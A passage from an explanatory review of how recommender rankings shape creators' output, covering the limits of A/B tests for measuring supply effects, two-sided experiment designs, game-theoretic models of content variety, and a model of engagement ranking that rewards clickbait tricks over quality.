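One possible explanation is that people who watch polished videos by famous people decide their own attempts aren't worth posting, while a feed of ordinary people makes it look possible to do well. But treated users also watched less, which left them more time to make videos. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, because the experiment didn't change either one without the other.

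They went on to build a structural model in which a user divides a fixed amount of time between watching, making videos and other leisure. The value of making a video in this model is

b₀ + b₁ × (popularity of recommended creators ÷ the user's own popularity)

plus a random term. The estimate of b₁ is negative, so users make fewer videos when the creators in their feed are much more popular than they are. This fits the comparison story but doesn't establish it, since the formula has comparison built in. The model also suggests that for several groups of users the platform would gain by recommending less popular creators, because the extra uploads would be worth more than the lost viewing. That conclusion depends on how much the platform values an upload.

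The experiment does not show how the hidden stars responded to losing part of their audience. A star who makes videos for a living may respond differently from someone who posts for fun.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the supply effect

Platforms usually test a new ranking with an A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of the system and compares them. If half of viewers get the new ranking, every creator still posts to both halves, so all creators get likes and replies from much the same mixture of the old and new rankings. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, point out that such a test would find a 0% effect on creators whatever the true effect was. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because no creator has worked under the new ranking alone.

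Both groups of users also draw on the same catalogue, as X's "Following" and "For You" feeds do, so any change in what creators post reaches both groups and cancels out when they are compared. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), which tests ways to recommend new uploads, calls this treatment leakage.

A test on a small share of viewers also gives creators little reason to change. Suppose the platform in the example tries engagement ranking on 10% of its viewers and keeps random order for the rest. Averaged over all viewers, a hostile post would then get about 8% more exposure than any other post, compared with 100% more after a full launch. Few creators would notice an 8% difference amid the normal variation in their statistics.

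The platform could instead split the creators and apply the new ranking to only half of them. But each viewer sees one list, so the two groups compete for the same places. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that one model has to rank the treated creators' items and another the control creators' items, and that the platform must then merge the two rankings.

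Because creators compete for views, an experiment can find an effect that would disappear if the platform treated everyone. Suppose that 100 creators share 1,000 views equally, so each gets 10. The platform boosts half of them to 12 views each, which leaves 8 each for the others. The boosted group now gets 50% more views than the other group, but if the platform boosts all 100 creators, everyone is back to 10. Mummalaneni and colleagues make this point about their own Twitter experiment, noting that multiplying every tweet's score by 16 would leave the order of the tweets unchanged. They boosted only about 0.8% of active users, so the control group lost very little, but their result does not predict what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone.

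The same limit applies to the boost for small creators. A platform can't give 99% of its creators 3.7 times as many views unless they started with less than about 27% of all views. Even then, the views would have to come from the stars, who might cut back. (A rule that favours hostile posts doesn't cancel out like this. Hostile posts gain at the expense of other posts however many creators the rule covers.)

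*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), a case study at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, describes this kind of interference for a feature that lets some creators stream in high definition. Because viewers have limited time and battery life, creators with the feature take viewing away from the others. According to the case study, ignoring this can produce a bias as large as the effect the platform is trying to measure.

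Creators also need time to adapt. Hron and colleagues say A/B tests measure an algorithm's effect on creators poorly, partly because of this delay and partly because it is difficult to assign creators to separate groups. If the French newspapers in Bauer and Soulié's study were responding to Instagram's change, they took about four months to do so, while many tests last only a week or two.

Running the test later doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the platform in the example launches engagement ranking, waits for creators to adapt, and then gives a small comparison group of viewers a randomly ordered feed. By then 40% of the catalogue is hostile, so 40% of that group's feed is hostile too.

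| Comparison | Engagement ranking | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before creators adapt | 33% | 20% | 13 points |
| Test after creators adapt | 57% | 40% | 17 points |
| Full change from start to finish | 57% | 20% | 37 points |

Both tests accurately show what one viewer's feed would be like under the other ranking, given the catalogue at the time, but neither result is close to the full 37 points.

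### What this means for published feed experiments

Most published experiments on feeds change which existing posts some viewers see, or in what order, and measure how those viewers react. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), for example, randomised the rank of posts from Reddit's r/popular feed to test whether a high position makes people see a post differently or engage with it more. This is useful evidence about the rewards creators face, but the posts' creators took no part in the experiment.

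*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video feed that changed about 0.25% of the recommended content for 10% of users. The change could have spilled over to the control group, because the recommender learns from everyone's behaviour and a video that treated users liked could also rise in other users' rankings. The paper argues that any spillover was small because few users were treated, their feeds changed only slightly, and the platform updates its models in batches.

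These are good reasons to trust the measured effect on viewers, but also to expect no response from creators, who would hardly notice a change to one recommendation in 400 for a tenth of the audience. In general, the smaller an experiment is relative to the platform, the better it isolates the selection effect and the less it can show about supply.

If a published experiment finds that re-ranking a feed barely changes how much hostility people see or how angry they feel, that finding applies to a fixed catalogue of content. The same ranking could have a larger effect if it were applied to everyone for years, or a smaller one if creators found a way around it.

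Hu and colleagues' paper includes a viewer-side test where the omission could have affected a real decision. In December 2022, the same Asian platform removed half of small creators' videos from the pool available to 4.5 million viewers. These viewers watched for 0.33% longer than the control group, which on its own is an argument for showing fewer videos by small creators. But the platform has hundreds of millions of users, so the test took away only a small fraction of the creators' audience. A full launch would have roughly halved that audience. If losing exposure reduces uploads as much as gaining it increases them, uploads would have fallen by about 3% in the first two weeks. It is harder to say whether viewers would have minded, but the most active ones, who account for 42% of viewing time, watched less when they had fewer small creators to choose from.

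### Splitting both sides of the platform

To observe the supply effect directly, a platform has to subject some creators fully to the new ranking. The most thorough design sets aside one part of the catalogue for control viewers and a separate part of the same size for treated viewers, as *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* describes. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) uses the same approach and keeps users and catalogue in proportion, for example by matching 5% of users with 5% of the catalogue. Each part of the catalogue can then develop under its own ranking.

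Both papers measure success by how many items reach a given number of positive interactions, over periods from a week to three months in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. This shows whether new items find an audience, but not whether creators make different items. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) comes closer to measuring production. Its system finds 200 users to show each newly uploaded item to, and the main creator-side measure is the number of creators active each day. To capture creators' responses, the split has to keep all of a creator's work under one ranking, since a creator whose posts fall under both would again receive mixed signals.

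Splitting the catalogue can itself reduce viewing. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-sided experiment at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, with no treatment at all, so any difference had to come from the design. Of two equally large groups of viewers, one could see new content from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on new content and finished 19% fewer of the items. For a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time fell by 29.8%. Effects on the feed as a whole were about a tenth as large, but creator experiments usually set out to study new content.

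The loss occurs because a recommender looks for the best match for each viewer, and the best of a few candidates tends to be worse than the best of many. Shen and colleagues show that the size of the loss depends on how common exceptionally good matches are. If p is the share of the catalogue that remains and match quality has a heavy tail, which means that exceptional matches are not too rare, the loss is approximately

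loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a lower α means a heavier tail. The size of the platform doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger catalogue wouldn't help. If exceptional matches are rarer, the loss does shrink as the catalogue grows, though often very slowly.

For viewing time, Shen and colleagues estimated α at 14.9. In a separate experiment that hid a random 10% of the catalogue from each viewer, the formula predicted a 0.71% loss of viewing time, and the observed loss was 1.18%, give or take 0.71 points. The formula did worse for the smallest group, where it predicted a loss of 21.3%, so they treat it as a guide to planning. To keep the loss of viewing time to 5%, each half of an experiment would need 47% of all viewers and creators, so the platform could run only one such experiment at a time.

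When both halves of an experiment have equally thin markets, most of this loss cancels out when the platform compares them. But the platform still learns how creators respond in a thinner market than the real one.

The Snap experiment also measured the effect of losing exposure. Creators in the 10% group received 32.1% less viewing time on new content than a comparison group with access to 70% of viewers, and submitted 2.4% fewer items. In the 2% group, viewing time was 46.3% lower and submissions were 3.6% lower. Both results work out to roughly 4% fewer submissions for each halving of exposure, close in size to the 3% increase per doubling on the Asian platform. The similarity may be partly luck, since Snap counted only viewing of new content, and other views may have made up for some of the creators' loss.

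### Designs that leave the catalogue whole

LinkedIn groups viewers around creators instead of dividing the catalogue. Su and Yan's method first assigns creators at random to treatment or control. Each viewer then joins the side whose creators they saw more often in the past 45 days. A creator's loss rate is the share of their past impressions that came from viewers assigned to the other side. The algorithm removes the creators who contribute most to this loss, reassigns the viewers and repeats. After five rounds on LinkedIn's feed, the overall loss rate had fallen from 30% to 17.5%, and 1.83 million of the 2.21 million treatment-group creators remained.

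LinkedIn used this design for 14 days to test a ranking that encouraged viewers to give creators more feedback. Creators in the treatment group were more active and more likely to stay. Su and Yan do not give the size of these gains, but they report that the previous version of the method would have been too weak to detect them.

Some leakage remains, which makes effects look smaller than they are. The loss rate in this test was about 11%. If the rate was the same for both groups, 89% of treated creators' viewers and 11% of control creators' viewers saw the new ranking. The measured difference would then be 78% of the true effect, and the platform could divide it by 0.78 to correct for the leakage. This assumes that each additional treated viewer affects a creator equally, which may not hold if the first few compliments matter most.

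The method also starts by dropping the creators with the largest audiences, typically the top 0.1%, because their viewers are spread across both sides of the experiment. LinkedIn reweights its results to represent all creators, but reweighting can't show how these most widely seen creators would respond.

A platform could also switch everybody back and forth between rankings, perhaps on alternate days. This avoids splitting people into groups, and Shen and colleagues list it as a fallback for markets that stay stable over time. Su and Yan argue that it works poorly for studying creators, because a creator who changes style under one ranking won't change back as soon as the other returns. Longer periods would help, but would leave the platform with few periods to compare.

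Other methods keep the ordinary creator-side test and correct its results with a model. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) models how the algorithm divides exposure among competing items, then estimates what would happen if every creator, or none, were under the new algorithm. This can correct for treated creators crowding out the rest, but it can't account for posts that creators would write only after months under the new algorithm, because the data contain no such posts.

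Even fully splitting creators and viewers into two groups would not stop all influence between the groups. Creators watch other people's posts, and Zeng and colleagues' experiment indicates that what they watch affects how much they make. If a platform applies the new ranking to a creator's posts but leaves the old one on their feed, they will keep seeing the kind of posts the old ranking rewards, and may copy them. Using the new ranking for both would fix this within the app, but creators could still pick up ideas from other platforms.

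## What do models predict about the variety of content?

The field experiments measured how much creators post and were too short to show whether a ranking eventually makes a catalogue more or less varied. Game theory offers another way to study this. A modeller specifies what creators can make, what they want and how the ranking turns content into exposure, then looks for an equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing only their own content. The content creators make in equilibrium is what the ranking rewards, at least for creators like those in the model. Most of the results below are theorems and the rest come from simulations, so none of them tests a prediction on real creators.

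### Shops on a street

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929), the oldest ancestor of these models, describes two shops on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Prices are the same, and everyone walks to the nearer shop. If the shops stand a quarter of the way in from each end, they split the customers equally and the average walk is an eighth of the street. But either shop can gain by moving towards the other, because it wins some of the customers between them and keeps everyone behind it. Both shops end up side by side in the middle, and the average walk doubles. If the street is a range of tastes and the shops are creators, competition for exposure leads the two creators to make nearly identical items.

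The result depends on prices being fixed and on there being only two shops. d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that it fails when the shops also choose their prices, because no stable prices exist when the shops are close together. This problem matters less for posts and videos, which are mostly free to viewers. A third shop is a bigger problem, because the outer two take customers from the middle shop by moving closer to it. The middle shop then gains by moving outside them, so the shops never settle.

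*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an early version for recommenders. In its example, creator A can make one of two items, creator B can make only one, and the recommender shows each of three users the item that suits them best. The numbers are the users' satisfaction with each item.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
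|---|---|---|---|
| A's first option | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's second option | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If A makes the second option, it reaches only user 3, and the users' total satisfaction is 2.6. If A makes the first option, it narrowly beats B's item for both user 2 and user 3, and total satisfaction is 2.0. A wants exposure, so it makes the first option, and user 3 gets an item they barely like instead of one they would have loved.

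Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also asked whether a fair recommender could guarantee a stable outcome. By "fair" they mean that it never shows a user a worthless item, gives equally good items equal chances, favours the best item and decides for each user separately. They proved that no such recommender can guarantee stability if it always shows something. Their solution, the Shapley mediator, sometimes shows nothing. If a user rates two items at 0.9 and 0.1, it shows the better one 85% of the time, the worse one 5% of the time and neither 10% of the time. Showing nothing could work for an app that places occasional adverts, but it would be odd in an endless feed.

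### The exposure game

Hron and colleagues let creators make any mixture of features, instead of choosing from a short list as in that example. Their exposure game describes each user and each item by a vector, a list with one number for each feature. The recommender scores an item for a user with the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For a user with 0.8 for comedy and 0.6 for drama, a pure comedy (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a pure drama (0, 1) scores 0.6. In real systems, the features come from statistical training and rarely have such clear names.

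Every item's vector has length 1, so more drama means less comedy, and an even blend of the two is about (0.71, 0.71). The chance that user c sees item i is

P(c sees i) = exp(c·sᵢ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(c·sⱼ / τ)

where sᵢ is the item's vector and the sum covers every creator's item. This formula is called a softmax, and τ is its temperature. When τ is close to zero, the item with the highest score gets nearly all the exposure. As τ rises, the chances even out. A high temperature can represent exploration, the practice of showing users items that don't have the highest score in order to learn how they react. It can also represent less deliberate sources of randomness, such as people scrolling past the first post. Each creator tries to maximise their average chance of exposure across all users.

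A stable outcome may not exist if each creator makes a single item. Suppose τ is zero and there are three equal groups of users: one likes only comedy, one only drama and one only horror. One of two creators blends all three genres evenly and scores 0.58 with everyone. The other can mix comedy and drama equally, score 0.71 with both groups and win two thirds of the users. The first creator can reply with 0.8 comedy and 0.6 horror, which wins the comedy and horror fans. Whatever one creator makes, the other can win at least two of the groups. The two creators can't both have two thirds of the audience, so one of them always has a reason to change.

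Hron and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists if creators can randomise what they make. They suggest that randomising can represent making several items and dividing time or money among them. If each creator makes only one item, they may keep changing it indefinitely, though whether they do in practice depends on how they learn.

### Why exploration can reduce variety

It seems natural that a recommender which explores more would help unusual creators, since it gives them exposure they wouldn't otherwise get. The exposure game predicts the opposite. Take four creators and two equal groups of users, comedy fans and drama fans. Three creators make the even blend, and the fourth is deciding whether to join them or make pure comedy. The formula gives these shares of exposure for the fourth creator:

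| Temperature | Even blend | Pure comedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 43% |
| 1 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 24.96% |

With comedy fans, pure comedy scores 1 and the blends score 0.71. At the lowest temperature, that lead gives a creator of pure comedy 86% of comedy fans' views. The creator gets almost no views from drama fans, but still gets many more in total than by making a blend. At a temperature of 1, the same lead brings only 31% of comedy fans' views, which doesn't make up for the loss of drama fans.

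When the temperature is high, small differences in score have roughly proportional effects on exposure. A creator then does best by raising their average score across all users, which means matching the average user. Hron and colleagues proved that, at a high enough temperature, there is an approximate equilibrium in which every creator makes this average content and none could gain more than a tiny amount by making something else. They also ran simulations with tastes estimated from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and the music service LastFM's listening data. At a temperature of 1, all the simulated creators converged on the same content, whether there were 10 or 100. At lower temperatures, they formed several clusters or stayed apart.

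But the incentive to converge becomes very weak as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 100, the comedy specialist in the example loses 0.04 percentage points of exposure by specializing. A real creator wouldn't notice that, and anyone with a slight preference for making comedy would keep making it. The model predicts uniform content at this temperature only because the creators in it care solely about exposure and respond to the smallest gain. The prediction is more believable at a moderate temperature, where average content still gets more exposure and the difference is large enough to matter.

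Low exploration doesn't guarantee variety either. With two creators, two features and a temperature of zero, the exposure game becomes Hotelling's model of competition along a street, and both creators can settle at the median taste. With more creators, some can do better by making something different from the rest, but these specialists often don't match their own audience's tastes exactly. In some equilibria, creators use what Hron and colleagues call protective positioning, placing their items between a user and the nearest rival so that the rival can't take that user.

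Exploration has a similar effect in a model where creators have a different goal. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, assume that creators maximise engagement, defined as the chance of being shown multiplied by how well the item suits the user. In simulations with user tastes from MovieLens, higher temperatures again led to more uniform content and lower ones to more specialisation. However, specialisation first appeared at a temperature of about 10, while Hron and colleagues' creators had already all converged at 1. The direction of the effect is the same in both models, but the same temperature can produce quite different results in each.

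Acharya and colleagues also solved a simple case in which each user likes one topic and each item's chance of being shown is proportional to its score. The share of creators on a topic then roughly matches its share of the audience. If 70 users want comedy and 30 want drama, seven of ten creators make comedy and three make drama, and none would gain by switching.

A varied catalogue doesn't necessarily give any user a varied feed. With low exploration, the catalogue may contain both comedy and drama while comedy fans see only comedy. With high exploration, users see items from many creators, but the items may be nearly the same.

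### Adding the cost of quality

All items in the exposure game have the same quality. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) lets creators choose an item's quality as well as its genre. An item is again a vector p, but it can now have any length. Its length, the norm ‖p‖, is its quality, and its direction is its genre. Raising quality increases the item's score with every user who likes any of its features, while changing genre can raise its score with some users and lower it with others.

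In this model, each user gets the item with the highest dot product, with no exploration, and a creator earns one unit for each user they win. Making an item of quality ‖p‖ costs ‖p‖ to the power β, however many people see it. The exponent β, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling quality multiplies the cost by 4 when β is 2 and by 16 when β is 4.

The simplest case has one user, two creators and β = 2, so genre doesn't matter and quality q costs q². No fixed pair of choices is stable. If both creators choose a quality of 0.5, either can win the user every time by choosing 0.51. They can keep outdoing each other up to a quality of 1, where the cost equals the whole prize. But if one creator chooses 1, the other does best to spend nothing, and then the first has no reason to spend so much.

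In equilibrium both creators therefore randomise. The chance that a creator chooses quality q or less is

F(q) = q², for q between 0 and 1.

A creator who picks quality q beats the other with probability q², so they earn q² on average, which equals their cost. Expected profit is zero at every quality from 0 to 1 and negative above that, so neither creator can gain by changing quality. Average quality is two thirds, but the user gets the better of the two items, which averages 0.8.

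More competitors make the user worse off in this case. With 11 creators, each has a smaller chance of winning and spends less. Average quality drops to about 0.17, and the best of the 11 items averages 0.69. The creators together still spend as much as the user is worth, but more of it goes into items nobody sees.

### When do creators specialise?

Genre also matters when there are two groups of users. Suppose half the users like only comedy and half like only drama. An item that scores 1 with one group needs a quality of 1 and costs 1. An even blend of the two genres that scores 1 with both groups needs a quality of √2, or about 1.41, and costs 2 to the power β/2. When β is 2, the blend costs as much as two separate items. When β is 4, it costs twice as much as they do, so specialising is the better strategy.

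If the groups' tastes overlap, a blend is easier to make. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the overlap by the angle θ between the two groups' vectors. An angle of 90 degrees means no overlap, and zero means identical tastes. For two equal groups and the ordinary Euclidean norm, creators begin to specialise when β passes

β* = 2 ÷ (1 − cos θ).

To see where this comes from, suppose that every creator makes the genre midway between the groups, and one of them considers tilting an item so that it is at angle a from the first group. The tilt helps with that group and hurts with the other. Given how the rivals randomise their quality, it pays if

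cosᵝ(a) + cosᵝ(θ − a) > 2 cosᵝ(θ/2).

For small tilts this becomes true when β exceeds 1 ÷ sin²(θ/2), which is another way to write β*.

| Angle between tastes | Extra quality a blend needs to match a perfectly aimed item for both groups | Threshold β* |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 41% | 2 |
| 60° | 15% | 4 |
| 30° | 3.5% | about 15 |

Below the threshold, every creator makes the same genre even though the recommender chooses content for each user individually, so personalised ranking doesn't guarantee varied content. At 30 degrees, costs would have to rise extremely steeply before it was worth making anything except the compromise.

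Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that above the threshold, under some technical conditions, the equilibrium has infinitely many genres for any finite number of creators. Creators don't know what their rivals will make, so they spread out over many mixtures of the two groups' tastes. Two genres, one for each group, appear only in the limit of infinitely many creators. Even then, each genre is shifted towards the other group's taste unless the groups have nothing in common. For example, when the groups' tastes are 60 degrees apart and β is 5, each genre is five or six degrees from the taste of its main audience.

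### Why specialists can make a profit

When all creators make the same genre, the one with the highest quality wins every user. If there were any profit to be made, a creator would spend slightly more on quality to take the whole audience, so competition pushes expected profit to zero, as it did with one user.

Specialists don't face such direct competition. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which two creators compete for one comedy fan and one drama fan, with β above 2. Both creators choose the same quality, and each picks a random mixture of comedy and drama. Whoever has more comedy wins the comedy fan, and the other wins the drama fan, so each always gets one user. Each spends 2/β and makes a profit of 1 − 2/β, which is half a unit when β is 4.

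At that point neither creator gains by trying to win both users. If a creator with an even blend raised quality by 10%, they would win 1.21 users on average instead of 1, but their cost would rise from 0.50 to 0.73, so their profit would fall slightly, to 0.48. Because specialists have less to gain from higher quality, users may get items closer to their taste but less well made. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether users are better off overall. Profit per creator shrinks towards zero as more creators enter, because the number of users is fixed.

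### What the models assume about creators

In both models, creators know how the ranking works, know what everyone else is doing and can place an item exactly where they want. Hron and colleagues consider exact placement the least realistic of these assumptions. A creator can add jokes or change a title without knowing how that will alter the numbers inside the recommender. Creators can partly make up for this by copying successful items. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) cites earlier work on competitions for search rank, in which publishers mimicked documents that had ranked highly before. But copying pulls creators towards past winners even where the models predict specialisation, so a real catalogue could be more uniform than a model's equilibrium.

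The models also assume that any given content is equally hard for every creator to make. In reality, a jazz pianist can't just switch to football commentary when the ranking changes. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect that differences in what creators find easy to make would increase specialisation. That seems right if creators are good at different things, but if most are good at the same popular thing, specialisation could decrease.

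In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026), each creator works in one category, and creators differ in ability. A platform funded by advertising decides who gets attention, knowing that more exposure leads creators to put in more effort. It gives no attention to low-ability creators, and it supports only very able creators in niche categories because the audiences there are small. The platform doesn't know how much each viewer values quality, so it can turn less of their enjoyment into advertising revenue. It responds by raising the minimum ability a creator needs to get attention, which can eliminate a niche category.

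### What they assume about users and platforms

Both models hold tastes and the total amount of attention fixed. If every creator makes content for the average user, users with unusual tastes get worse matches but never leave. The models therefore can't show how uniform content might hurt the platform, or what happens if those users do leave and the average taste moves further from the tastes of anyone like them.

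Both models also give the recommender each item's features and each user's taste, which makes exploration look worse than it is. The main reason to explore is to learn what people like, and a recommender that already has this information makes poor matches without learning anything from them. This is part of the reason Acharya and colleagues find that users do best at low temperatures. Exploration also doesn't have to be random. A platform that tries a new jazz recording on people who probably like jazz gives the recording's maker a better chance of finding an audience than one that tries it on everybody.

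Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, drop the assumption that the platform knows users' tastes perfectly. Their platform estimates tastes from noisy data using regularisation, a standard technique that shrinks estimates towards zero to reduce the effect of noise. The shrinkage is strongest where data are scarce. In one example, the catalogue has nine trend items and one niche item, and a user's true taste is 0.6 for trend and 0.8 for niche. Without noise, regularisation at strength 1 gives estimates of 0.54 for trend and 0.40 for niche, so the estimates wrongly rank trend above niche for this user.

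With a fixed catalogue, a wrong estimate of a user's taste does harm only if it changes which item is ranked first. When creators can adapt, some tailor their items to the estimate, so even a small error affects what they make. The damage is modest in this example, because an item aimed at the estimate still gives the user 96% of the value of one aimed at their true taste. But the same shrinkage pulls every user's estimate towards trend content, and creators shift towards it too. In simulations where users mostly preferred trend content, Wang and colleagues found that the best shrinkage strength was 10 or more with a fixed catalogue and between 0 and 1 when creators adapted.

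Finally, all exposure in the two main models comes from the algorithm and none from followers, whose views can make it worthwhile for a creator to stay specialized. In the four-creator example at a temperature of 1, the comedy specialist could increase their exposure from the algorithm by a ninth by switching to the blend. But if a fifth of their views had come from followers, losing more than about 44% of those views would outweigh the gain. The models should therefore fit best on platforms where followers account for the smallest share of views.

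### Where the models agree

Both main models predict more varied content when users' tastes are further apart. In the exposure game, when tastes are similar, creators converge at lower temperatures, meaning with less randomness in the ranking. In the model with production costs, similar tastes raise the threshold for specialising. Both models also predict that creators may all make the same thing even under a personalised ranking, and that competition can leave no stable outcome in which each creator sticks to one item. These shared predictions don't depend on whether quality is costly to produce or whether the ranking includes randomness, so they are the safest to apply to other settings.

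The effect of exploration is less certain. It appears in both models that include a temperature, but Jagadeesan and colleagues' model has none, so it can't be used to check the effect. The prediction that specialists make profits depends on production costs, which the exposure game leaves out. The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold β*, but in the exposure game, having more creators makes it harder for them all to converge.

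Even when models predict that everyone will make the same thing, they differ on what it will be. Suppose three users like only comedy and one likes only drama. In the exposure game, creators match the average user when exploration is high. In the cost model, when β is at or below the threshold, they choose the genre that maximises the product of the users' scores, which gives the drama fan more weight than the average does. In Acharya and colleagues' engagement game, each creator does best by concentrating on a single feature, so at high temperatures they all make comedy.

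| Model | Each comedy fan's score | Drama fan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure game, high exploration | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Cost model, β at or below the threshold, quality 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Engagement game, high exploration | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A prediction of "uniform content" could therefore mean a compromise that everyone can tolerate or one that leaves a minority with nothing.

The threshold for specialising also depends on how the costs of different features combine. If creators paid only for an item's strongest feature, they could add an equal amount of drama to a comedy at no extra cost, and a single-genre equilibrium would exist at any β. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' calculations with MovieLens tastes, specialisation became more likely when the recommender used more features to describe people, so an engineering choice could also affect the variety of content. The MovieLens data cover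 what viewers like but not what films cost to make, so they can help to estimate the threshold but can't show whether real creators are above it.

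## When does ranking by engagement reward quality, and when tricks?

An item can get more engagement because it is good or because it has a misleading headline. Most of the models so far can't distinguish these cases. For example, in Acharya and colleagues' engagement game, the amount a user engages with an item is also the amount they benefit from it, so creators who chase engagement serve users by definition. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) separates engagement from benefit. In its model, an item's engagement rises with both its quality, which users like but which takes a lot of effort to produce, and its gaming tricks, which take little effort and make the item worse for users.

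People retweet a careful post because they value it and quote an offensive one to argue with it, so a platform that counts retweets may treat the two alike. Watch time rises when a video has substance, but also when its editing keeps people watching after they have stopped enjoying it. A single item can have a lot of both quality and tricks, such as a well-researched article with a clickbait headline.

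### How the model works

In the simplest version, an item with quality q and tricks g has these properties:

engagement = q + g

user's utility = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the baseline utility a user gets from an item made with no effort. A unit of quality costs 1 and a unit of tricks costs γ, which is less than 1 and may be zero.

The creators choose their items at the same time. A user then arrives, and the platform shows the item with the highest score among those that would give this user a utility of at least zero. Zero is what the user would get by doing something else, so users leave if every item would give them less. The creator of the item shown earns 1, and all creators pay their costs whether or not anyone sees their work.

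The user's option to leave is essential to the results. If users accepted anything, creators with free tricks would add them without limit.

### Three rankings compared

Suppose there are two creators, tricks take no effort, and all users have a tolerance of 1 and a baseline utility of 1. A user's utility is then q − g + 1.

If the platform ranks by engagement, each creator adds free tricks until the user's utility falls to 0, which happens when g = q + 1. Engagement is then 2q + 1, so the creator with the higher quality wins. As in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, no fixed pair of qualities is stable, so both creators randomise. Each creator must be equally happy with every quality they might choose, so their chance of winning must rise exactly as fast as their cost. The chance that a rival chooses quality q or less is therefore q, which means each creator's quality is spread evenly between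 0 and 1. Users consume the higher of the two qualities, which averages 2/3, along with an average of 5/3 units of tricks. Their utility is 2/3 − 5/3 + 1 = 0.

If the platform ranks by quality, tricks don't help, so creators leave them out. Creators compete on quality as before, so consumed quality is again 2/3, but utility is now 2/3 + 1 = 5/3.

If the platform recommends at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances of being recommended, so creators put no effort into quality or tricks. The user then gets the baseline utility of 1.

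Ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality does, but the tricks cancel both the benefit of that quality and the baseline utility. So users would be better off with random posts that nobody worked on.

### Why costlier tricks can lower quality

Now suppose a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality. Creators then use fewer tricks, but consumed quality also falls, from 0.67 to about 0.14.

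Each creator's total spending is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, for the same reason as before, and the one who spends more has the more engaging item. But the spending now goes to tricks first, because they are the cheapest way to raise engagement and users tolerate one unit of them without any quality in return. That first unit used to be free and now costs 0.5, so a creator who spends less than 0.5 spends it all on tricks. Beyond that, each further unit of tricks needs a unit of quality to keep the user from leaving, and the two together cost 1.5. A creator who spends s, where s is above 0.5, therefore produces quality of (s − 0.5)/1.5, which is at most a third.

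The winner's spending is the larger of two draws, which has density 2s. Average consumed quality is then

∫ 2s × (s − 0.5)/1.5 ds, from s = 0.5 to s = 1, which is 5/36, or about 0.14.

A quarter of the time, both creators spend less than 0.5 and the user sees an item with no quality at all.

| Ranking | Consumed quality | Consumed tricks | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, free tricks | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
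| Engagement, tricks at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues proved this more generally. When all users have the same tolerance, consumed quality under engagement ranking falls steadily as γ rises towards 1, for any number of creators. Consumed quality matches its level under ranking by quality only if tricks are free. In the worked case, it is about 0.005 when γ is 0.9.

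The theorem covers only tricks that take less effort than quality. If a unit of tricks took more effort than a unit of quality, creators would raise engagement through quality alone. The outcome would then be the same as under quality ranking, with consumed quality back at 0.67 and utility at 1.67. In this model, a platform that makes tricks somewhat harder gets less quality, but it would recover all the lost quality if it made tricks harder than quality work.

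### Would publishing the formula help?

Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform could improve the quality of what people consume by publishing its ranking formula. Creators who don't know the formula have to work out how to game it. Publishing it would remove that work, which in the model leaves more effort for quality. The researchers encourage platforms to keep releasing their algorithms, as Twitter did in 2023.

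But if publication works the way the model suggests, users could see better work and enjoy it slightly less. In the worked case, going from half-effort tricks to effortless ones raises consumed quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but lowers users' utility from 0.08 to 0, because the extra quality comes with even more tricks.

The model may also be wrong to assume that every use of a trick takes effort, because learning a formula is closer to a one-time effort. Someone who has discovered that angry replies count for a lot can use this in every later post. Publishing the formula can also discourage a trick. Peter Mick, for example, read X's code and warned his readers that fishing for replies might hurt them.

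The result is a good reason not to assume that secrecy protects quality, but it is weak evidence that publication makes users better off.

### Why tricks and quality rise together

In equilibrium, the items with more tricks are also the ones with more quality. This follows from the user's option to leave. Suppose a creator makes an item with some quality and leaves the user with a utility above zero. The creator could replace a little of the quality with tricks, keep engagement the same and save money, so they would never leave any utility to spare. Any item with some quality therefore has just enough of it to stop the user leaving:

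q = g/t − α

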